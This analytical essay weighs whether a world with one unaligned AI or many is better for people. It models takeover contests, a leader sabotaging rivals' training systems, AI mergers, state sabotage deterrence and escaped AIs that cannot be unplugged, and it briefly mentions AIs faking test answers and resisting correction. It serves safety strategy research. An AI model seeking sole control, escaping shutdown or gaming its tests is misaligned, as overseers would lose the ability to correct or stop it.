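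With many AIs, it also matters whether one caring AI is enough to save people or one indifferent AI is enough to kill them. Suppose each of ten AIs independently has an 85 per cent chance, Greenblatt's estimate, of having a faint motive to spare people. At least one of them almost certainly cares, so people do better than under a single AI if one caring AI can buy or defend the Earth. But there is only a 20 per cent chance that all ten care, so people do much worse if any one of them can boil the oceans. Greenblatt's reasoning fits the second case, because he expects a rapid industrial expansion even if only some of the AIs want one, unless the AIs reach an agreement or the others fight to stop it. If the AIs' motives are closely correlated, people's odds are nearly the same with ten AIs as with one.

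A single AI looks safer for people while factories are spreading over the Earth, unless rival AIs have already agreed to leave the planet alone. Rival AIs look better for people if they still need human labour or have strong reasons to respect human property. If a single AI needed nothing from people, they would have only its goodwill to rely on.

### Saving people and saving what they value

People could survive but lose almost everything they hoped for from the future. An AI that cared slightly about people might destroy the biosphere but keep everyone alive in a shelter, or scan people's brains and run them as software. They might be comfortable, but they would have no say in what happened to the galaxies.

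If their property were secure, humans would keep some of the universe's resources. Even the 0.01 per cent share that Shulman and Bostrom imagined leaving to humans would come to about two million galaxies, enough to try out many ideas of a good society. To keep that share, people would have to invest as well as the AIs did.

Human values could also outlive humans. If a tenth of the AIs cared about good lives and kept their share of the galaxies, they could fill two billion galaxies with happy beings, even if other AIs had dismantled the Earth for its metal before space colonization began.

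## What decides whether one AI or many end up in control?

AIs with good goals can keep a tenth of the galaxies only if several AIs survive the early contest for power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judged that many AIs would be safer for people than one, and they spend most of *The Polarity Problem* on how likely each outcome is. They assume that the first very capable AI will want to disable every rival while it still can, because a rival could later interfere with its plans. Whether it succeeds depends on how quickly the next AI can protect itself.

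### Attack, defence and the length of the lead

The model's variables are all lengths of time. *Takeoff* is the period from an AI's creation until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. *Lag time* is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's. *Attack time* is how long an AI needs after takeoff to carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival, and *defence time* is how long it needs to make itself safe from such an attack.

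Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, the second AI starts 15 days after the first, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 12. The first AI can strike on day 130. The second finishes its takeoff on day 115 and its defence on day 127, so it survives with three days to spare. If the lag were 20 days, the defence would be ready on day 132 and the first AI would win. In general, a single AI wins when:

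attack time < lag time + defence time

In this model, takeoff time delays both AIs equally, so a ten-year takeoff leads to the same result as a ten-day one.

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as uncertain. Suppose the averages are the 15, 30 and 12 days above, and each duration follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 days. Lag plus defence minus attack then averages −3 days, with a standard deviation of √27, or about 5.2 days. The leader wins if this total is above zero, which has a probability of about 28 per cent. If defence took only 3 days on average, with a standard deviation of 1 day, the probability would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

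A cruder method needs only guesses about which durations are longer. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even with no lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader wins before its rival finishes taking off. In one of the paper's examples, someone expects a lag of months and attack and defence times of days, and gives these two cases a combined probability of 92 per cent. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92 per cent, because the leader sometimes wins in the other cases too.

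Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions are fairly likely to hold, partly because cyberattacks seem easier than cyberdefence when neither side invests much. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the defender is safe only if they happened to find the same one. A defender that can find nearly every flaw is in a much better position, but repairs still take time to reach users. *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group Epoch AI's findings on AI models that anyone can download, includes an example from October 2026. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

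### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model makes eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four in the table in detail and discuss the rest briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Both AIs act as soon as they can | The leader attacks only if the likely gain is worth the risk |
| The first AI attacks and the second defends | Little, since the second AI rarely dares to attack |
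| Each knows which of them is ahead | Both lean towards defence |
| There are only two AIs | The leader has to beat every rival, so a single winner is less likely |
| An attack works exactly when the rival has no defence ready | Relative ability matters, and so does the shape of takeoff |
| They meet only once | Left for future work |
| Neither sees what the other decides | The leader has to allow for its attack prompting a defence |
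| They can't bargain | Several AIs are more likely to survive if trade is worth enough |

Suppose the leading AI values sole control at 100, coexistence at 50 and a failed attack at 40. It will attack if it thinks it has more than a one in six chance of winning. If its rivals would retaliate so harshly that a failed attack is worth 0, it will attack only if it thinks its chance is better than one in two.

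An AI trying to take control is less likely to succeed if it has to defeat more rivals. If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of working against each of five rivals, and the chances are independent, it beats all five only about a third of the time. But if all five run similar software with the same flaw, the chance stays close to 80 per cent. Similarity between models would therefore help one AI defeat the rest, as well as reducing the number of independent chances of good values.

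An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has reason to defend itself, because its own attack might come too late and another AI's attack might already be on the way. Uncertainty therefore leads to peace in this model, whereas private information can cause war in Fearon's model. The models differ because Fearon's rivals can use information to reach a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs could, because the leader would still gain by attacking after its rival had made concessions.

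They also note that aligned AIs might be slightly less capable than others, because alignment adds constraints. The scruples Carlsmith lists could similarly handicap AIs that had good goals by luck. In that case, if one AI in ten were good, the chance that a single winner was good would be below 10 per cent.

### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the shape of takeoff affects whether one project ends up in control. In his example, the leading project is six months ahead of its rival. Its AI takes nine months to get from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. If the rival develops at the same pace, the leader has a strong superintelligence three months before the rival's AI drives most of its own improvement. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

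The shape of the growth curve makes no difference in the basic model, where the lag is always six months. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it could matter if the chance of winning depended on relative ability. For example, each side's chance might equal its share of their combined ability. In that case, if ability grows by the same amount every month, the leader is twice as capable as its rival after a year and has a two in three chance of winning. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable and has a 98 per cent chance.

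Millidge, who hopes that competition could preserve good values, concluded in January 2026 that a single winner is fairly unlikely. He argues that a single winner would have to double its ability several times before its nearest competitor catches up. With a three-month lead, an AI that doubles its ability every six months is only 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, it is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times.

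In early theories of self-improving AI, capabilities could double within hours or even seconds, because an AI was assumed to think about as fast as a computer chip performs basic operations. Current models write at most a few thousand tokens a second, and training a successor takes months. Self-improvement would also need more chips and power plants, which take time to build. Returns seem to diminish as well, since each equal improvement in a language model's predictions takes a multiple of the resources used for the last. If growth slows, competitors catch up with the leading AI.

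Much of this assumes that AI companies will keep improving AIs as they do now, through new training runs. An AI that learned continuously, or rewrote the software around its network, wouldn't have to wait for one. The case for a single winner also has support from AI forecasters. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff worked on the timeline forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, expects the race between AI companies to be won by whichever builds the best feedback loop between AI and AI research. It says this would be decisive if coding agents speed up research as much as Anthropic believes. Leading an industry is much less than controlling the world, but a loop that strong would widen the leader's advantage every month.

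A leader might also win without being far ahead in everything. Its quickest option would probably be to break into the computers its rivals use to train their models. It could delete the models or introduce small, hard-to-trace errors that make them worse. Deterrence works only if the victims survive and can tell who attacked them, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent both. Buying up the world's chips or winning political power would take much longer, giving rivals time to respond.

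Even if no AI wins quickly, a slightly stronger one could pull ahead, since more resources usually mean faster growth. Human empires and companies tend to get harder to run as they grow, because their members pursue their own interests and communicate poorly. An AI made of copies that share goals would have much less trouble with this.

Millidge thinks that coalitions would usually stop such a leader. He draws a comparison with strategy video games like *Civilization*, in which a player who gets ahead of computer opponents almost always wins, but human opponents see the danger and unite. A leader three times as strong as each of four rivals could beat any one of them but would be weaker than all four together. European powers restrained one another similarly in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. But a coalition would not stop an AI 8,000 times as strong as its members. It could also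 fail if its members noticed the danger too late or each waited for the others to fight, or if the leader won some of them over by promising a share of the winnings.

### How large are the leads in late 2026?

The leading developers are close in capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first with 169 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The best scores have risen by about 15 points a year, so Google was two to three months behind. Leads have also become shorter. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

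Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a similar result from a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March, the top models of four American companies were within 25 points of one another on a chess-style rating scale, so voters would prefer the first model's answer to the fourth's only about 53 per cent of the time.

Chinese models are a few months further back. They have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Anyone can run and modify open-weight models, so they spread an ability to thousands of groups at once. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

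Open-weight models may lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, the area that matters most for attack and defence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM 5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months for a slightly older version of GLM 5.3, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

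All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The gaps are also long compared with the model's other quantities. With a lag of 60 days and a defence time of 12 days, the leader would win if it could attack within 72 days. No company's AI can yet permanently disable all its rivals, but if a two-month lag persists until one can, that might be enough for the leader to win.

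Whether the leads will grow depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. The same page estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates held for two years, Anthropic's spending would grow by a factor of 1.8 relative to OpenAI's, so one company could pull ahead even without self-improving AI.

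Heavy use of agents doesn't prove that research is going much faster. In a test described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and agents are improving quickly. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon hasn't reached the company's thresholds for automating or greatly accelerating AI research. FutureSearch gives a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google will report crossing one of them by the end of 2027.

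### Would many stay many?

Even if several AIs survived the first contest, Millidge suggests that expansion into space would give one of them another chance to win. An AI that controlled most of the Sun's energy but couldn't destroy its rivals, or didn't want to, could stop them from launching probes while it sent out its own. It would have to keep this up until its colonies were too well established to dislodge, which might take thousands or even millions of years. There would then be several AIs around the Sun and one everywhere else. To a total utilitarian, this would be practically the same as having a single winner from the start.

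In 2025, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and an AI safety researcher called plex discussed whether a world of many AIs can last. Plex thought it would be unstable by default, partly because of the slow erosion that Bostrom feared and partly because more capable agents can steer towards situations that give them still more influence. Plex doubted that a rule would help without someone to enforce its spirit. For example, if every AI had to look after 100,000 conscious humans, each would find the way to do so that used the fewest resources.

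Tang answered that competitors can also become parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from independent bacteria. A union like this can look like one agent from the outside and many from the inside. Plex thought that people in such a union would end up irrelevant. A weak AI might likewise survive as a useful component while its goal no longer influenced anything.

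They also disagreed about restraint. Tang pointed out that governments agreed to phase out Freon, a gas that damages the ozone layer, before alternatives were ready at scale. Plex replied that nobody has ever held back a technology as economically and militarily important as AI, and that an AI's steps towards dominance would be easier to hide than to detect. But Tang accepted that a peaceful community would lose to an aggressor it could not punish, and both wanted stable rules at the top with plenty of freedom underneath, not a world of fully independent rivals.

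Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that a single winner wouldn't last. The essay holds that minds and states stay united only while they face outside resistance. An AI that ruled everything would still need specialized parts, such as separate data centres, and these would eventually compete for resources. Its goals would also stop making sense as it changed the world, much as the eighteenth-century idea of liberty has become harder to apply. The essay adds that mathematicians have tried and failed to design an agent that provably keeps its goals as it improves itself.

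The argument from human history is weak, since people can't restore themselves from a saved copy and AIs can. Failing to prove that an agent will be stable also doesn't show that it will be unstable. But if Palladium's argument is right, a single optimizer could eventually break up into many rivals. Their goals would all be decayed versions of one AI's goal, so they wouldn't provide many independent chances of a good one.

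### Merging instead of fighting

AIs with different goals could also merge into one by agreement. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants forests, and in a war between them the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning and the second 40 per cent. They could build a successor that pursued both goals, check it together, hand over everything they owned and shut themselves down.

The two AIs would have to be careful about how their successor combined their goals. If it gave paperclips a weight of 0.6 and forests 0.4, and both goals were linear in resources, each unit of resources would count for more as paperclips. The successor would then make only paperclips, so the forest AI would never agree. The AIs could avoid this by fixing a 60–40 split of the resources in advance. Adding the weighted goals works better when returns diminish. If each goal's satisfaction is the square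 root of its share of the resources, the successor does best by giving paperclips about 69 per cent and forests the rest.

The merged AI would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with no rivals to fight, race or threaten. Unlike an AI that had won a war, it would pursue the goals of both sides. If a thousand equally powerful AIs merged and a tenth of them had good goals, about a tenth of the resources would be certain to go to those goals. If value is linear in resources, this is as good as a one-in-ten chance that a single winner with good goals gets everything, except that the merger would also avoid the losses from war.

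Merging would also solve the problem of providing shared goods. Suppose each of the thousand AIs gives its private goal a weight of 1 and good lives a weight of 0.01, all the goals are linear, and the successor averages them. A unit of resources used for one AI's private goal then adds 0.001 to the successor's total, while a unit used for good lives adds 0.01, because all thousand AIs care about them a little. The successor would use everything for good lives, with no need for taxes and no chance to free-ride.

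The terms of a merger would depend on what each AI could expect without it. Humans and AIs too weak to threaten anyone would get no weight in the merged AI's goal unless a stronger party cared about them. In Fearon's model, a rival with a 1 per cent chance of winning a war would accept a deal that gave it nothing if it expected to lose more than 1 per cent of the prize's value by fighting. A leader that far ahead could therefore merge peacefully with all its rivals and still direct almost everything to its own goal.

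## Should someone pessimistic about alignment push for many AIs?

An AI that gets far enough ahead can keep almost everything, whether it fights its rivals or merges with them. People who want AIs with different goals to share the future would have to act before any AI gained such a lead, probably while humans were still in control. Some writers think they should. If developers will probably fail at alignment whatever anyone does, it may still be worth trying to end up with several unaligned AIs, since that may be better than ending up with one.

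*Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy*, a forum discussion, includes the boldest version of the idea, in which developers would create many different AIs at once and hope that a few turned out aligned by luck. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a more cautious version. The researchers argue mathematically that nobody can guarantee that a generally intelligent AI is aligned, because it will explore behaviour its makers never planned for. They recommend a mixture of AIs, each partly aligned with different human values, that restrain one another's extremes.

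Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* uses the US Constitution as its model. The framers set institutions with conflicting aims against one another, mainly to avoid tyranny, rather than trying to design a government with perfect values.

These proposals rely on some of the AIs being at least partly aligned. Someone more pessimistic can't assume that, but may hope that many AIs care slightly about good lives, which they could fund together.

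### Making a single winner less likely

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the most specific recommendations. In their model, anything that slows the leader's attack, speeds up its rivals' defence or shortens the lead makes it more likely that several AIs survive.

More AI projects would probably mean shorter leads, since some of the new ones would fall between the leader and its nearest rival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that having more projects would make people safer overall. Humanity would then find it harder to agree never to build power-seeking AIs, and harder to find and disable any that appeared.

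They are more confident about giving defenders a head start. Developers could find and fix the weaknesses in their own systems before any AI attacked, perhaps with AI tools that write the fixes automatically. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that the US National Security Agency tell companies about the software flaws it has discovered or bought, and help fix them. It also recommends building systems out of isolated parts, each with access only to what it needs, so that a hacker who breaks into one part can't reach the others.

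Limiting the AIs' resources would help by giving an AI that is behind more time to prepare its defence. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the second AI is 51 days behind. The leader attacks on day 100, and its rival would have been ready on day 101. If a shortage of computing power makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack comes on day 150, but the rival is ready on day 126. The shortage adds more days to the attack than to the defence, and doesn't lengthen the lead.

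Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it may be easier to influence what the AIs believe and want. Developers could withhold information about rivals, for example, so that no AI could be sure enough of its lead to attack. Such secrecy seems hard to sustain while companies publish their models' test scores.

Developers could also make sole control less attractive to AIs, for example by giving them goals that put much less weight on the distant future. The AI in an earlier example, which valued sole control at 100 and coexistence at 50, would attack if its chance of winning was above one in six. If it valued coexistence at 90, it would attack only if that chance was above five in six. But developers who could reliably set an AI's goals this way would already have solved part of the alignment problem.

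Another option is to make the AIs' software more varied, so that one method of attack can't defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that developers might then be unable to use one alignment method for every AI. AIs with different software could also have similar values, because values depend more on training.

The earlier formula for the effective number of independent AIs suggests that varying how AIs are trained would raise that number more than adding companies would. Five equal companies whose AIs' values have a correlation of 0.3 amount to about 2.3 independent AIs. Adding five more companies raises this to 2.7, while keeping the original five and reducing the correlation to 0.1 raises it to 3.6. Nobody knows how to reduce the correlation by that much, though companies could try training on different texts and with different methods.

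Releasing a model's weights would put AI in many more hands but add little variety, unless users retrained their copies heavily.

People could also build the tools that AIs would need to make agreements. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes personal AIs that look for deals and negotiate them, and programs that can read one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate. These tools are meant to help people share power with AIs they trust, but unaligned AIs could also use them to avoid war. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public commitment that anyone who breaks an AI treaty will lose more than they gained by breaking it. He hopes that a future superintelligence created by such a breach would also learn from the commitment how to remedy it, but an unaligned AI might understand this and see no reason to act on it.

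### Changing what the AIs are like

Influencing the AIs' character may be more useful than influencing their number. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) considers which misaligned AIs would be the least bad to lose control to, and suggests trying to produce AIs that have no spite (a desire to frustrate others for its own sake), that value extra resources less the more they have, and that care at least slightly about people getting what they want. Such an AI would be easier to bargain with and more likely to leave humans a small utopia, whether it ruled alone or had rivals.

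The plan depends on some traits being easier to instil than obedience. It may be very unnatural for an AI to let people correct it, since correction usually gets in the way of its goals. A lack of spite might be much more common. Researchers could test which training methods produce models without spite, for example by comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models also trained on cooperative games.

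Forethought is cautious about simply training a model to behave well in test cases, because people can't realistically test an AI in a situation where humans have lost control, so good behaviour in tests might not carry over. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that tested best, though a model might recognize the test and fake its answers. Forethought considers all these plans much worse than successful alignment. It also sees less reason to care about how misaligned AIs on Earth treat one another than about how they treat humans or aliens, some of whom might have values close to ours.

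### Deterrence between governments

Governments might also prevent a single winner by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that built a superintelligence could use it to dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone, so its rivals have reason to sabotage the project either way. They could start by spying and secretly tampering with the AI's training, then attack the data centres' power or cooling systems, and finally fire missiles. A state that expected this would have little reason to try to build a superintelligence.

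Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI powers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable will take effort. They advise states to build data centres far from cities and to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. AI inspectors could examine a data centre and report only whether it was breaking the rules.

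In the "Multipolar Strategy" that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the rival powers are states, not AIs. The plan would postpone superintelligence but not ensure that several superintelligences arrived together. It could still appeal to a pessimist about alignment who thinks that letting AIs do all AI research at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control.

Critics doubt that threatening sabotage would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it hard to see how close their rivals were to superintelligence. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that developers themselves can't predict what their next model will be able to do, so foreign spies have little chance of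 knowing when a project has gone too far. Inspections would help, but states are supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage, and they can't make a precise threat without inspections.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress. A state that expected superintelligence to bring it permanent dominance might well accept a delay.

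Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They argue that vague threats can work, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke retaliation. Their argument requires MAIM to last only until states have agreed on better ways of checking one another, and they think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

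This is a reasonable reply to the worry about vagueness, but it does little to address the worry about delay. MIRI instead proposes drawing the line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Both are far easier to observe than a model's abilities, though the world would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

MAIM also conflicts with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's advice to strengthen defences. Defences that protected a weaker AI from the leading one would also protect the leading one from governments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Repairing ordinary software, such as the programs that run hospitals and power stations, conflicts less with MAIM because it protects people without making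 any AI project harder to stop.

### How much extra risk is worth taking?

Steps that make a future with many AIs more likely could also make alignment less likely, for example by speeding up the race between companies. A simple calculation shows how large a drop in the chance of alignment a pessimist should accept.

Suppose an aligned future is worth 1, a future with many unaligned AIs is worth 0.05, and a future with one unaligned AI is worth 0.01. The chance of misalignment is 90 per cent, and if it happens, one AI and many AIs are equally likely. The expected value is then:

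0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.127

If people raise the chance of many AIs, given misalignment, from 50 to 70 per cent, the expected value rises by 0.0072 to 0.1342. An unaligned future is then worth 0.038 on average, so each percentage point added to the chance of misalignment lowers the expected value by about 0.0096. The gain disappears if the chance of misalignment also rises, from 90 to about 90.75 per cent.

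In general, the largest rise worth accepting is:

m × d × (V − W) / (1 − U)

Here *m* is the chance of misalignment, *d* is the increase in the share of unaligned futures that have many AIs, *V* is the value of having many unaligned AIs, *W* is the value of having one, and *U* is the average value of an unaligned future after the change. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Gain if misalignment stays the same | Rise in misalignment that cancels it |
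|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0072 | 0.75 points |
| Misalignment is 50% likely | 0.0040 | 0.42 points |
| Misalignment is 99% likely | 0.0079 | 0.82 points |
| Share with many AIs rises only to 55% | 0.0018 | 0.19 points |
| Many AIs are worth 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.18 points |
| Many AIs are worth 0.25 | 0.043 | 5.3 points |
| Many AIs are worth −0.05 | −0.011 | None, since the change does harm anyway |

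Pushing for many AIs makes more sense the more pessimistic someone is about alignment, because there is less to lose. For someone who thinks misalignment is 90 per cent likely, racing cancels the gain if it destroys 7.5 per cent of the remaining chance of alignment. At 99 per cent, it would have to destroy 82 per cent of that chance. Above about 99.2 per cent, even destroying all of it wouldn't cancel the gain.

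The result depends even more on how much better many AIs are than one, which is the least certain number. In Forethought's model of trade with easygoing powerholders, a single powerholder gave an expected value of 0.0001, and 10,000 independent ones gave 0.43. With these figures, pushing for many AIs would be worthwhile even if it removed the entire 10 per cent chance of alignment. But if the 10,000 were identical copies of five AI models, the expected value was only 0.0005. A rise in the chance of misalignment of less than a hundredth of a percentage point would then cancel the gain.

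Someone who judges futures by human survival would use different numbers. If people had a 95 per cent chance of surviving with aligned AI, 50 per cent among many unaligned AIs and 30 per cent under one, pushing for many AIs would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of misalignment by less than about 7 percentage points. If a single unaligned AI were safer for people than many, as Greenblatt's reasoning about industrial races suggests, pushing for many would do harm even if it didn't raise that chance.

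### Does pushing for many AIs mean racing?

People can narrow the gap between developers by speeding up the ones behind or slowing down the one in front. If a company with a 60-day lead spends 30 days on safety tests, it halves its lead and may make its AI safer. A less careful company might then overtake it, but an agreement among the leading companies would reduce that danger. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing the most advanced AI, with more outside observers. A slower race with short leads might suit both people who hope for alignment and people who want several AIs if alignment fails.

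Speeding up the companies that are behind is much harder to defend. They would have less time for safety work, and the leader would have more reason to hurry. With the figures in the main example, raising the chance of misalignment by one percentage point would make the effort worse than doing nothing.

### Who should have access?

Giving powerful AI to everyone would also give it to terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a strong advantage in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on essential services, and that nobody can take back a model's weights after releasing them. They want states to track advanced AI chips as closely as enriched uranium.

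Wide access might not even keep power divided. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which many people own AIs that obey them and can improve themselves. Anyone could tell their AI to hide, build factories out of sight, improve itself and attack first, and an unaligned AI could do the same without an order. The post compares the owners' situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with new players constantly joining. It concludes that a handful of AIs might coexist for a while, as nine nuclear states have done, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to cooperate.

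A supporter of many AIs can accept most of this, since a few careful developers who trained their models differently would provide most of the possible variety. Companies could give ordinary users access while keeping the weights private.

### Would a clear leader be safer?

A developer with a long lead could use the time to make its AI safe, and might also stop others from building dangerous AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* sets out the hope that the first groups to control a very capable AI will see the danger, declare a global halt, and use the AI to enforce it. They could then solve the harder problem of giving an AI good values before building one that acts on its own. If having a clear leader raised the chance of alignment from 10 to 12 per cent, the loss from giving up those two points would be more than twice the gain from having many AIs in the main example.

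A thorough pessimist would reply that this plan needs a powerful, obedient AI, which they expect developers to fail to build. If the leader's AI is unaligned, a long lead only makes it easier for that AI to win. Foresight Institute adds that a rival state might start a war, perhaps a nuclear one, if it merely believed someone else was about to take over the world with AI.

The leader might also have trouble stopping its own AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that US officials couldn't quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped control. Officials might not be able to locate the AI, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. These problems weaken the case for relying on a leader to correct its mistakes, but they would be worse with ten escaped AIs than with one.

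### What if many AIs are no better?

*What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a thousand AIs with a thousand strange goals are no better than one. If developers could make one AI in ten good, people might get a tenth of the universe by building many AIs and hoping the good ones would strike a deal for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near that level of success. If they are right, both unaligned futures are worth almost nothing, and racing between developers would be a pure loss.

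Many AIs could also be worse than one. A critic in the Godzilla discussion fears that unaligned AIs would torture people to blackmail aligned ones. Suppose the future with many AIs is worth 0.05 if nobody carries out such threats on a large scale, and −1 if somebody does. A 3.8 per cent chance that somebody does would lower its expected value to 0.01, the value of the future with one AI.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their recommendations should be reversed for readers who think a single AI is safer. That would mean helping one project get further ahead, which is hard to recommend to someone who expects that project to lose control of its AI. Someone who wrongly believed that one unaligned AI was better could then hasten the takeover.

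### Can anyone make a difference?

Few people decide how many companies build advanced AI, and a single researcher or official might change the odds only slightly. But the same person probably has little influence over alignment too, so the choice between the two aims depends on how much they can affect one relative to the other. In the main example, lowering the chance of misalignment by one percentage point is as valuable as raising the share with many AIs by about 27 points. A person should therefore work on the number of AIs only if they can move that share at least 27 times as far as they could move the chance of misalignment.

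Some people might be able to influence how many AIs there are. An official who approves mergers between AI companies, or decides who can buy advanced chips, has more direct influence on the number of developers than on whether anyone solves alignment. But these decisions also affect how much developers race, and the official would have to predict both effects.

### Steps that don't depend on the answer

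People who disagree about whether one AI or many would be better can still support the same work to make misalignment less likely. In the example, lowering the chance of misalignment by one percentage point is worth about 0.0097, more than raising the share with many AIs by 20 points.

Tools that find and repair software flaws make it harder for an unaligned AI to take over from people or from other AIs. Someone who preferred a single winner might object that the tools also help its rivals survive. Suppose a future with one unaligned AI is worth 0.05 and a future with many is worth 0.01, and the tools raise the share of futures with many, among those where people lose control, from 50 to 60 per cent. The tools would still be worth having if they lowered the chance of people losing control by 0.4 percentage points.

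Limiting access to computing power would slow AI research and leave more time to agree on safety rules. Reliable inspection of data centres would help governments enforce a halt or a treaty, and might later help AIs trust one another. Training models not to be spiteful would be useful whether an AI dealt with rivals, subjects or only humans. Forethought also suggests testing whether language models can adopt surrogate goals and keep them when they design their successors. Surrogate goals could prevent terrible threats between AIs, and would also help if the AIs were aligned but the people controlling them were enemies.
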